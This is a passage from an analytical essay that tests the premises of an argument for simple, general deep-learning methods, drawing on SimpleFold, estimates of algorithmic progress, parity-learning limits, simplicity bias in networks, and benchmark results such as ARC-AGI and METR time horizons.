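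*SimpleFold* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) removed all of this. The network, developed at Apple, uses standard transformer blocks and works much like an image generator. It starts from random atom positions and moves the atoms step by step towards a plausible structure for the given sequence. A protein's shape stays the same when it turns in space, and many earlier networks had this fact built in. SimpleFold instead learned it from training examples that were rotated at random.

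The table gives average TM-scores, which measure how well a predicted shape matches the real one, where 1 is a perfect match. CASP14 is the harder of the two tests. ESMFold, a specialised model from Meta, replaces the related sequences with the output of a protein language model but keeps the table of pairs.

| Model | CAMEO22 | CASP14 |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 0.863 | 0.845 |
| ESMFold | 0.853 | 0.701 |
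| SimpleFold, 3 billion weights | 0.837 | 0.720 |
| SimpleFold, 100 million weights | 0.803 | 0.611 |

SimpleFold comes close to AlphaFold 2 on the easier test and scores about 85 per cent as high on the harder one. It improves with size, particularly on the harder test, so a larger version might narrow the gap.

SimpleFold's training data makes it a weaker example of doing without specialised design. Only about 160,000 of the structures came from experiments. For the largest model, Wang and colleagues added almost 9 million structures predicted by AlphaFold and ESMFold, so more than 98 per cent of the examples came from specialised models. SimpleFold may have learned from these examples some of what its designers left out of the architecture.

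An earlier attempt suggests that the extra data mattered. *FoldToken2* (2024) trained a 12-layer transformer with a similar method on about 16,000 structures, and it worked less well than hoped. That network was also much smaller and represented proteins differently, so the amount of data may not fully explain the difference in results.

SimpleFold also has some chemistry built in. Part of its training loss measures errors in the distances between nearby atoms, and a rule-based chemistry program supplies a reference shape for each amino acid. The experiment shows that a general architecture can learn most of what specialised models encode about folding. It is still unknown whether anyone could have reached this accuracy from the experimental structures alone, without first building something like AlphaFold 2.

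### Is the simplicity only apparent?

A sceptic can accept all these results and reply that the term "standard transformer" now covers a lot of engineering. Modern networks contain normalisation steps, which rescale the numbers inside the network to stop them growing or shrinking out of control. The Adam optimiser adapts the step size for each weight using averages of recent slopes. In a mixture-of-experts model, a learned router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward layers, so the model can have more weights without using them all for each token. Developers also filter the training text, build practice environments for reinforcement learning and surround the finished model with a harness, which is software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. OpenAI's selection procedure for o1-ioi was one such harness.

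The objection is strongest if these additions account for much of deep learning's success. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tries to estimate how much each one contributed to pretraining efficiency. It measures an improvement by the computation saved, so a method that reaches the same loss with a tenth of the computation counts as a factor of 10. Anson Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated the total improvement for language models between 2012 and 2023 at a factor of 22,000.

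Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern transformer and reversed its improvements one at a time, including the optimiser, the normalisation and the way it represents position. Most gave less than a twofold gain. All the changes together, including the switch from an LSTM to a transformer, gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

They then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and found that the gap between the two widened with scale. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The gap between an old-style and a modern transformer stayed nearly constant. They extended these trends to 2023 computing budgets, which gave a total saving of about 3,360-fold. The shares in the table use logarithms because the factors multiply.

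| Source of the saving, 2012–2023 | Factor | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else included in the estimate | 2.6 | 12% |

If these figures are roughly right, most of the gain in efficiency came from one design that fits into a page or two of code, and the long list of other refinements explains little of it. But an LSTM is also a simple, general network that learns by gradient descent, and by this estimate it would have needed hundreds of times more computation. This doesn't undermine Premise 1, because both designs build in little. But the choice between simple designs can still matter a great deal, and the field took years to find the right one.

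The figures are uncertain, however. The largest network in these experiments had 29 million weights, and the result for 2023 assumes that the LSTM trend continues far beyond that size. In Epoch AI's *the least understood driver of ai progress*, Ho objects that the extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that more careful tuning might have helped the LSTMs, and that the earlier estimate is 6.5 times their total. Better data might explain some of the difference, but they ran no experiments on data.

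Patel and Han (2026) did run such experiments in *pretraining progress is mostly data*. They combined model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public text collections from the same years, and tested the resulting small models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data contributed a factor of 12 and better model design a factor of 3.7. All the designs were transformers, so the comparison leaves out the largest item in the table above.

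The 2019 collection consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The 2025 collection started from a much wider sample of the web, and its makers trained a classifier to select text likely to improve a model. This selection is engineering, and on these figures it contributed more than the changes to the network. Patel and Han caution that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have more capacity to spare for poor text.

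Gundlach and colleagues also think that efficiency measurements undervalue work on model design, because many refinements mainly allow developers to train larger models without the process breaking down. In their own experiments, they found it almost impossible to enlarge a transformer trained with plain SGD on batches of more than 128 examples. Without such refinements, a simple network might therefore be impossible to train at the scale where it becomes useful.

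### General parts and specialised ones

Defenders of premise 1 can reply that most of this engineering is the same in every domain. For example, SimpleFold's feed-forward layers, position encoding and Adam-type optimiser are all standard in language models, and protein researchers invented none of them. Normalisation keeps numbers in a workable range whether they represent words or atoms. Cannell allowed for an overall network plan and a small set of adjustable settings, and these parts fit that description, although there are more of them than the word "simple" suggests.

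These architectures also change slowly. Ho compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model released almost six years later. The newer model uses a mixture of experts and different forms of attention and position encoding, but he finds that the two algorithms are not very different. If progress had depended on building in more knowledge of particular subjects, the later design should contain much more of it.

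The reply works less well for training environments. Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) describes a supply chain of companies that build environments to teach models particular skills, such as navigating a web browser or using Excel for financial models. He doubts this would be necessary if current systems were close to learning as people do. Each environment is specific to its domain, and developers have to pay for each one.

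However, the environments do not change the architecture. A model trained on spreadsheets has the same attention and feed-forward layers as before, and the same learning method adjusts its weights. People contribute by choosing the tasks and deciding what counts as success, which bears on premise 4, the claim that success does not come from human knowledge entering by another route. A harness is closer to built-in structure, because people write its rules and the model does not learn them. General tools such as a file system or a way to run code add little task-specific structure, whereas o1-ioi's submission schedule was useful only for one contest.

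Premise 1 is therefore well supported for networks, but less so for whole products. Anyone who cites a finished AI system as evidence for it needs to say which parts of the system they mean.

### Hard cases for the word "simple"

A network found by automated search, in which a program tries many architectures and keeps the best, is hard to classify even when everyone agrees on the facts. The network may be irregular in ways no person would have designed, although the search program is short. It makes sense to count the search as part of the learning, in which case the designers built in little. Choosing one design out of a million also adds only about 20 bits of information, less than three letters of ordinary text take up on a computer. The network is still simple by Cannell's measure, though finding it may have taken a million training runs.

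Pretrained weights raise a different problem, because they can be counted as either built in or learned. SimpleFold receives amino acid sequences as processed by ESM2, a language model with 3 billion weights that other researchers had already trained on protein sequences and that stays fixed while SimpleFold learns. The system therefore starts with an enormous amount of prior information if we count only its training on protein shapes. We could instead include ESM2's training and treat the system as two general networks that learned in turn. This second view seems fairer for premise 1, because no person wrote ESM2's weights, but then the data and computation used to train ESM2 should be counted too.

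AlphaProof relied on Lean's proof checker, a hand-written program that contains exact rules of logic. The checker can reject an invalid proof but cannot produce a valid one, so AlphaProof still had to learn how to search, as AlphaZero did with the rules of chess that its designers supplied. The checker provides a completely reliable reward, but only in subjects that people have expressed in a formal language. Nobody can write a comparable checker for a legal argument or a medical decision, so AlphaProof's success is weak evidence that the same approach would work in law or medicine.

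## Gradient descent as a universal learner

Premise 2 is that one generic method, gradient descent, does the learning. The method counts as universal only if three conditions hold in many domains. The network must be able to represent the right function, training must find weights that fit the data, and the trained network must give right answers on new data. Meeting one condition doesn't guarantee meeting the next. For example, a network may fit every training example and still do no better than chance on new ones.

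### What a network can represent

Around 1990, George Cybenko, Kurt Hornik and others proved the universal approximation theorems. These imply that a network with a single, wide enough hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as we like.

Many networks use units that pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. Three of these units can form a tent shape. If r(x) is the output of one unit, then r(x) − 2r(x − 1) + r(x − 2) is zero up to x = 0, rises to 1 at x = 1, falls back to zero at x = 2 and stays there. Overlapping tents of different heights can be added together to approximate any continuous curve, and narrower tents approximate it more closely.

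The theorems put no useful limit on the number of units. Ten tents may be enough for a function of one input, but an equally fine grid over 30 inputs has 10^30 points. Functions that a computer can calculate quickly need far fewer. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) starts from the known result that a network of size about T² can represent any yes-or-no function that a program computes in T steps. Representation is therefore rarely the obstacle. The ability to represent functions also can't explain deep learning's success, because, as Wilson (2025) points out in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, older methods with fixed building blocks can approximate almost anything too.

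### What training can find

Abbe and Sandon proved a much stronger result, about training. A problem is learnable in polynomial time if some algorithm can learn it with a number of examples and steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. Mathematicians use this as a rough boundary between feasible and infeasible problems. Abbe and Sandon showed that SGD, given one example at a time and a suitable starting point, can train a network of manageable size to learn any problem learnable in polynomial time, almost as accurately as the other algorithm would.

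The network's ability to learn depends mostly on its initial weights, which the designer sets so that the SGD updates carry out the steps of another learning algorithm. The designer doesn't need to know which function the network will learn. The same initial weights can even work for every problem that is learnable within a chosen limit on examples and time.

In practice developers start from random weights, which the proof doesn't cover. Abbe and Sandon see no obvious practical reason to run an algorithm in this roundabout way. But their theorem rules out one objection to premise 2, that the update rule alone makes SGD too weak for some feasible task. A critic has to add an assumption about the starting point, the noise or the number of examples in each batch.

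#### The hidden subset

With such assumptions, gradient descent fails on some easy problems. Suppose each input is a string of 30 bits, and somebody secretly picks a subset of the 30 positions. A parity function labels a string 1 if it has an odd number of ones in those positions, and 0 otherwise. The learner sees labeled strings and has to predict the labels of new strings.

There are 2^30 possible subsets, or about 1.07 billion, and any two of them give the same label on exactly half of all strings. For example, the subset of positions 1 and 2 agrees with the subset of positions 2 and 3 only when positions 1 and 3 hold the same bit, which is half the time. A guess that is wrong about a single position therefore predicts no better than chance.

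Gradient descent needs partial success to build on, and here there is almost none. Whatever yes-or-no function the network computes, its squared correlation with the candidates averages less than one billionth. The gradient over all the data is therefore almost the same whichever subset is correct, and a tiny amount of noise is enough to hide the difference.

Linear algebra solves the problem easily. Each position is treated as an unknown that is 1 if it is in the subset and 0 if it isn't, so each example gives one equation. For example, if the strings 100, 110 and 011 all have the label 1, the first shows that position 1 is in the subset, the second then shows that position 2 isn't, and the third then shows that position 3 is.

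With 30 positions, 40 random examples are almost always enough to identify the correct candidate. A wrong candidate matches each label with probability one half, so the expected number of wrong candidates that match all 40 is 2^30 divided by 2^40, or about one in a thousand. But gradient descent averages over the examples, which loses the information that identifies the correct candidate.

Abbe and Sandon proved that noisy gradient descent over the full data fails to learn parities from any starting point, even when the noise is exponentially small. It also fails with large enough batches. SGD can succeed from a specially built starting point because single examples preserve details that averaging removes. The proof of failure covers runs of fewer than 2^(n/10) steps on strings of n bits, a limit of 8 steps at 30 bits but about a billion at 300. The 30-bit case shows the mechanism, but the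 guarantee of failure only becomes meaningful for longer strings.

Abbe and Sandon (2018) report the same difficulty with ordinary training from random weights in *Provable limitations of deep learning*. They drew grids of 13 by 13 squares, coloured each square black with probability one half, and labelled each picture by whether the number of black squares was odd or even. They trained a network with three hidden layers on 1,000 of these pictures using SGD. It learned to label the training pictures but did no better than guessing on new ones.

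Gradient descent can learn from photographs because their features are correlated. In Abbe and Sandon's example, the objects in a picture are related to whether it was taken outdoors, which is related to whether the top left pixel is sky blue. A random network is likely to respond slightly to that pixel, so training has something to improve. Gradient descent can also learn parities on subsets that stay the same size as the strings get longer, because there are relatively few such subsets. For example, there are only 4,060 ways to choose 3 positions out of 30.

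A parity over many bits also becomes easier to learn if the training data include the running result after each position, because each step then depends on at most two bits. Worked solutions in a language model's training text can help in a similar way. When they do, the model's success is partly due to the people who wrote out the steps.

### No free lunch

Özkural cited the no-free-lunch theorem to support the point that every learner needs some bias. David Wolpert's 1996 version implies that every learner gets exactly half of the unseen cases right, averaged over all possible ways of labelling inputs yes or no. For any rule that fits the training data and answers "yes" to some new input, another rule fits equally well and differs only in answering "no" to that input. If all rules are equally likely, the training data carry no information about the correct answer for the new input.

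In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) dispute the common argument that Wolpert's no free lunch theorem means each field needs a specially designed learner. They argue that real data contain patterns that a random draw from all possible data would almost certainly lack. They measure this by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. A very short program can print a million alternating zeros and ones, but a million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list. Of all strings of a given length, at most one in 512 can be shortened by ten bits. Wolpert's theorem therefore averages over problems that are nearly all noise. A learner that favours simple patterns can do well in many fields if their data are simple too.

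Goldblum and colleagues tested whether networks have this preference. In one experiment, they trained convolutional networks on tables of data on topics such as advertisement clicks and airline delays, turning each column into a pixel. Convolutional networks are built on the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related, which was wrong for these data, but the networks still performed well.

Another experiment tested GPT-3 on number sequences generated by short formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on as i increases from 0. The probability that GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as the shortest formula for it got longer. The largest version of GPT-3 favoured simple sequences more strongly than much smaller versions did.

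GPT-3 could have learned this preference from its training text, so Goldblum and colleagues also generated sequences with untrained GPT-2 networks, whose weights were random. These networks also produced simple sequences, such as one symbol repeated, far more often than chance would. Training strengthened the preference.

The same reasoning partly answers the reader who told Cannell in 2015 that choosing an architecture for each task was itself a learning problem. That choice needs little data. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that if researchers compared 100 million models on 20,000 held-out examples and picked the best, there is a more than 99 per cent probability that its accuracy on further examples would be within 3.4 percentage points of its score in the comparison.

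The parity example limits this reply. A 30-bit parity has very low Kolmogorov complexity, since a few lines of code and a list of positions are enough to compute it, yet gradient descent struggles to learn such functions. To be learned easily, a pattern must therefore be simple in a way that suits the network. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge the related limit that a transformer does a bounded amount of computation for each input, so it can't carry out many short algorithms that would generalise well.

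### A preference for simple functions

"Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization" (Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues, 2017) showed that convolutional networks could learn to fit images with random labels. Networks of the same kind generalised well when the labels were correct. This seemed puzzling because the architecture evidently did not rule out absurd functions, and theories that judged a model by how much noise it could fit gave no reason to expect good results on new data.

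Wilson disagrees, arguing that a learner can allow every function and still favour some of them, which he calls a soft inductive bias. The one-weight model y = wx, by contrast, can learn only straight lines through the origin. Wilson's example is a polynomial with powers up to x^15 and a heavier penalty on higher powers. It can bend through noisy points, but if the points lie on a line, it fits the line. In his tests, it did at least as well as a quadratic and an unpenalised polynomial on both small and large datasets. Because such a simple model can also fit noise and still generalise on structured data, he concludes that Zhang's result did not require a new theory.

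#### Solomonoff's prior

Ray Solomonoff proposed the most general version of this preference in 1964. His prior covers every program and gives a program of K bits a weight of 2^−K, so a 10-bit program has about a thousand times the weight of a 20-bit program. The learner discards the programs that contradict the data and predicts with a weighted average of the rest. No computer can carry out this method exactly, but the method precisely defines an ideal learner with no knowledge of any particular domain.

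Wilson uses the same weights to limit how much worse a real network can do on new data. Suppose a trained network compresses to K bits and its designers trained it on n examples. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new data ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

A network that compresses to 10,000 bits and makes no mistakes on a million examples will, with 99 per cent probability, be wrong on at most 5.9 per cent of new cases. If it compresses only to a million bits, the limit rises to 59 per cent, which is useless for a yes-or-no question. The number of weights does not appear in the formula, so a huge network can have a good guarantee if training leaves it highly compressible. For one network with millions of weights, Wilson reports a guarantee of at most 16.6 per cent error on CIFAR-10, a standard test with ten kinds of image. The guarantee applies only to new cases from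 the same source as the training data.

#### Measuring the preference

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) measured networks' preference for simple functions on a problem small enough to analyse in full. A yes-or-no function of 7 bits has 128 possible inputs, so there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) such functions. They drew random weights for a ten-layer network 100 million times and recorded which function each draw produced. Simple functions appeared far more often than complex ones, and the probability of a function fell roughly as 2^−K, where K was an estimate of its complexity. This resembles Solomonoff's prior, although nobody had designed the network to imitate it.

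The rate of decline matters because the number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K. In the ordinary network, this growth roughly cancelled the decline, so random weights were about as likely to produce a function of one complexity as of another. Mingard and colleagues then spread the starting weights more widely, which weakened the preference for simple functions. The simplest functions were still about 10^25 times more likely than an average function, but that was no longer enough to offset the number of complex ones.

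Both networks were trained on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that picks one at random does no better than chance on the other half. When the target function was simple, the ordinary network made far fewer errors than the one with widely spread weights. Both did badly on very complex targets, as expected from the no-free-lunch theorem. Networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs also did worse when their starting weights were more widely spread.

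These results qualify Cannell's idea that an untrained machine consists mostly of random noise. The weights may be random, but the functions they produce are heavily biased towards simplicity. This supports premise 1, because the bias comes from a general design and contains no facts about any subject. But the bias depends on settings that people had to get right, such as the spread of the starting weights.

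### How much depends on gradient descent

If random weights already favour simple functions, gradient descent may matter less than premise 2 suggests. Perhaps only the randomness in SGD is unnecessary. Many researchers believed that the noise from small batches steers networks towards solutions that generalise. In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) removed that noise by computing every step from all 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. Their network reached 95.68 per cent accuracy, comparable to a strong result with SGD, but they needed more training steps, a cap on the size of each step's gradient and an added penalty that imitated a side effect of SGD.

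This result is consistent with Abbe and Sandon's proof that full-batch training is weaker than SGD. Their proof depends on functions such as parities, for which averaging over many examples obscures the answer. With photographs, a network can make progress by learning part of the answer, so averaging does little harm.

Other researchers have dropped gradients altogether and used guess and check, which draws random weights until a network fits the training data. Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues found in 2022 that such networks generalised about as well as networks trained by gradient descent. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) notes that the tasks were very simple. This was necessary because the method is far too slow on larger ones. A random function fits n yes-or-no labels with probability 2^−n, about one in a thousand for 10 labels and one in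 a million for 20. Networks can beat these odds on structured data, but not by enough to make the method practical.

Chiang and colleagues explained their result with the volume hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well fill far more of the space of possible settings than those that generalise badly, so almost any search would land on a good solution. *Neural Redshift* (2024) attributes this to the architecture. Its experiments reproduced the result with a different loss, but not with a network that lacked the usual preference for simple functions.

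Later work has found cases where the gradient does matter. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo et al., 2025) studies matrix factorisation, which theorists use as a simplified stand-in for a full network. It proves that guess and check generalises worse as the model gets wider, and can be inferior to gradient descent. Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), argues that gradient descent learns simpler mappings faster, which would add to whatever preference the architecture has.

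The amount of data may explain some of the disagreement. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) estimated how many weight settings of small binary-weight networks reach each level of training and test accuracy. Gradient learning generally did better than random sampling, but by less as the training set grew. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) is compatible with this result. Solutions that networks find with a large data set also fit a smaller one, but they take up little of the space of solutions to the smaller problem, and adding data rules out many of the others.

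This research suggests that some of the good generalisation credited to SGD comes from the architecture and the data. Gradient descent is still the only practical way to find good weights in a large network, and Wilson agrees that nobody would use guess and check instead. Premise 2 therefore holds best for the combination of a flexible network, a preference for simple functions and a fast search. It also depends on premise 1 more than it first appears to, because a generic search can succeed across domains only if the network's design already favours suitable functions.

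### Simple solutions and shortcuts

A preference for simplicity can also lead a network to learn the wrong solution. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that problems that took evolution millions of years to solve and have puzzled engineers for decades are unlikely to have trivial solutions. When a simple system appears to solve one, it is probably using a superficial feature that happens to work in the training data. A system that relies on such a shortcut can pass a test on held-out examples from the same source but fail under slightly different conditions. Wilson's guarantee doesn't cover these failures, because it assumes that the source stays the same.

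The features that help training get started can be shortcuts of this kind. A blue pixel in the corner gives a network an early clue that a picture shows an outdoor scene, but a network that relied on it would fail on cloudy days. Training will correct this only if the data include enough pictures taken on cloudy days.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network that predicts accurately has also learned the law governing its data. They trained a transformer on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict the planets' next positions accurately. They then trained it further on a small number of examples to predict the force acting on a planet, which should have been easy if it had learned Newton's law of gravitation. Its force predictions were poor, and a program that searched for a formula that fit them found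 one that made no physical sense. The formula also changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

Newton's law is short, so a learner with Solomonoff's prior would strongly favour it. The transformer learned something else that was good enough for its task. A defender can reply that the task didn't require learning about forces, since Kepler described planetary orbits accurately with ellipses decades before Newton explained them. That is a fair defence of the network as a predictor of orbits, but an AGI would have to apply what it learns to new questions. The study therefore counts against a strong reading of premise 2, on which a system that learns to predict well also learns the underlying explanation.

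In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Akarsh Kumar and colleagues raised a similar worry about how networks organise what they learn. They compared small networks that each produce a single picture, such as a skull. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. Kumar and colleagues trained the others with SGD to produce the same pictures. Changing a single weight in the evolved skull network could open and close the mouth while the rest of the skull stayed intact. Similar changes to the SGD network distorted the picture in ways that made no sense. The paper describes the SGD network's organisation as fractured and entangled, because it scatters related information and mixes unrelated information.

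Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models have the same defect, and that it limits creativity and further learning. Their experiment shows that two networks can give identical outputs while differing greatly inside. It is weaker evidence about language models, which have to handle an immense variety of text and can't succeed by reproducing one picture. The evolved networks were also unusual because people had steered them through a long series of other pictures.

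Some results with more varied data are more encouraging. Wilson cites a finding that vision transformers can respond more consistently than convolutional networks when an image shifts sideways, even though only convolutional networks have this consistency built in. In practice, it is inexact because of how convolutional networks sample the image. He also reports that language models trained on ordinary text can, without further training, forecast numerical series about as well as models built for forecasting. In both cases, a generic learner learned a regularity that its designers had not built in.

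### From small networks to large ones

Most of the experiments on simplicity used networks far smaller than a modern language model, but the preference for simplicity appears to persist in larger ones. It was stronger in the largest GPT-3 model than in the smaller versions, and Wilson reports that, after training, larger networks can often be compressed to fewer bits than smaller ones. Mingard and colleagues also found that their small network behaved much like a theoretical network of infinite width.

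It is less certain that this explanation applies to models such as GPT-4. Mingard and colleagues separate the question of why large networks generalise at all from the question of what makes some much better than others, and their results address only the first. They think much of the progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from further biases that training introduces, including the learning of useful features. If so, the optimiser matters more for the systems closest to AGI than for a network with 7-bit inputs. Researchers can't test this with guess and check, because random sampling would never produce a working language model.

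Language models also have more data for each weight than these small networks. The original puzzle was why a network with more weights than training examples picks a good solution out of the many that fit perfectly. Wilson notes that this puzzle doesn't arise for many language models, because they can't fit all their training text exactly. Part of the reason they generalise may simply be that they have so much data.

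The negative result about parities carries over with more certainty, because Abbe and Sandon proved it for every network whose size grows polynomially with the input. Enlarging the network within that limit does not help noisy gradient descent find a large hidden subset. Finding one requires a different procedure, such as linear algebra, or data that break the problem into smaller steps.

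## Benchmark success and what it measures

Premise 3 is that deep learning systems quickly came to lead benchmarks in very different domains. The scores support this much better in 2026 than they did when Cannell wrote. Most of the disagreement is about what the scores measure.

### The record in 2015

In the 2012 ImageNet contest, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses per photograph. A convolutional network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton missed the right category 15.3 per cent of the time, against 26.2 per cent for the next-best entry. By early 2015 a Microsoft network had an error of 4.9 per cent. The researcher Andrej Karpathy tested himself after practising the task and had an error of 5.1 per cent.

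In speech recognition, Microsoft researchers reported in 2011 that a deep network cut the share of words transcribed wrongly in recorded telephone conversations from 27.4 to 18.5 per cent. The older method needed more than six times as much training speech to do about as well.

DeepMind's 2015 Atari system learned from screen pixels and the score. With the same architecture and settings for all 49 games, it reached more than 75 per cent of a professional tester's score on 29 of them. It scored nothing on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are rare. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and each network played for the equivalent of about 38 days, while the human tester had about two hours of practice.

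In 2015, deep learning worked on many kinds of task, but no single network could recognise a face, transcribe a sentence and play a game. Even for Atari games, researchers had to train a network from scratch for each game.

### The record in 2026

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, uses the same weights for tests in mathematics, programming and unfamiliar games. The table compares early and recent best scores on three hard tests. ARC-AGI-2 consists of puzzles on coloured grids, ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, and FrontierMath Tier 4 contains research-level mathematics. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

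| Test | Early best score | Recent best score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% (May 2025) | 92.5% (July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 0.50% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6%, on a corrected set (September 2026) |

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 changed abruptly. After the test's release, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Astra's score on FrontierMath Tier 4 corresponds to 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch keeps private.

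More attempts by the same model would not have produced these gains. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that GPT-5 made about 100 further attempts at ten problems it had failed to solve in 32 runs, and solved none of them. Later models did much better, though part of the improvement came from corrections to the test, because no model can get credit for solving a problem correctly when the recorded answer is wrong.

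Progress is still uneven across subjects. Epoch combines many benchmarks into a single index, on which Astra scores 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. Lee breaks the index down by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra sets a record of 170 in mathematics but scores 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 has 167. These gaps are small and all the scores are strong, whereas an Atari-playing system and a speech recogniser could not do each other's tasks. Scores on different tests tend to rise together, so records on a dozen tests are weaker evidence than a dozen independent results would be.

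### Measuring ability in hours

A percentage score on a test is hard to relate to anything outside the test. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by researchers at the nonprofit evaluator METR, proposed measuring AI ability by how long tasks take people. They timed skilled people on software and research tasks, ran AI models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve relating each model's success rate to the time people took. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in human time, at which its success rate is 50 per cent.

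A simple curve of this kind is p = 1 / (1 + t/h), where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs and h is the horizon. On this curve, a model with a horizon of 40 hours, or one working week, is dependable only on much shorter tasks. It completes half of 40-hour tasks, 80 per cent of 10-hour tasks and about 95 per cent of two-hour tasks.

OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. The horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. METR updated its measurements in November 2026. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a human about a work week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. If the horizon grew from 110 minutes to 40 hours between the releases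 of o3 and Astra, its doubling time was a little under four months. This roughly agrees with the reported rate, although METR changed the tasks in between.

METR had to change its tasks because models were becoming too capable for the old ones. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026). By May, METR was warning in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. At that length, one task can more than double the estimate given by the curve above. If the ten longest tasks take 16 hours each, a model that solves eight of them gets a horizon of 64 hours, and a model that solves nine gets 144 hours. A precise date forecast from such a curve therefore depends on very few failures.

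The speed-up could also be an artefact of which tasks METR chooses to measure, a possibility raised in the LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x/year*. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave some reassurance by re-estimating 14 models on a larger set of tasks, as the new values generally fell within the old margins of error. But both sets consisted of software and research tasks, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) acknowledges that AI capabilities vary greatly between kinds of task.

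### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

François Chollet, an AI researcher formerly at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that benchmarks such as ImageNet measure skill rather than intelligence. A developer can obtain skill at almost any fixed task by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough training data. A chess program built this way may beat the world champion yet be unable to learn draughts.

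Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks. Roughly, his formula divides how far the system has to generalise by the sum of its priors and its experience, then averages the result over the tasks. DeepMind's Atari networks matched the human tester's skill on some games, but they needed about 450 times as many hours of practice. The tester also brought a lifetime of experience with moving objects, which is why Chollet wanted to account for priors too.

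He designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to hold priors and experience roughly constant, so that differences in score would reflect efficiency. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes the format. Each task shows two to six pairs of small coloured grids, in which an unknown rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to let objects fall as if under gravity, or to delete everything except the largest shape. The test-taker must apply the rule to a new grid, and the next task has a different rule. A person should need only the most basic knowledge, such as objects, counting and simple geometry.

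This makes ARC relevant to Cannell's argument. A network that masters each benchmark only after seeing millions of examples shows that the training method is general, but not that the trained system can pick up a new skill quickly, as people do all the time.

#### What the fall of ARC shows

The third version of ARC turned the puzzles into games in which the player must explore, work out the goal and the rules, and plan how to reach the goal. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, describes how it measured efficiency in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It had about 500 members of the public play the games, and used the median number of actions among those who completed each level as the human baseline. In its better configuration, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average.

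ARC Prize had expected people to remain more action-efficient than AI systems, even on games the systems could complete. Because that prediction failed, the result is stronger evidence than another high score would be. Astra also wrote compact notes on the games in a notation it made up as it went along, giving objects short codes, recording rules and listing the next moves in order. This is hard to reconcile with the view that language models only retrieve answers they have seen.

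However, the measure covers only part of Chollet's denominator, because it counts actions within a game but not what the model learned beforehand. Astra's pretraining involved far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and developers can train later models on similar games. A defender can fairly reply that people also start with long experience and an evolved brain. But then the test compares how two well-prepared players learn a new game, and it is weaker evidence of how efficiently either of them prepared.

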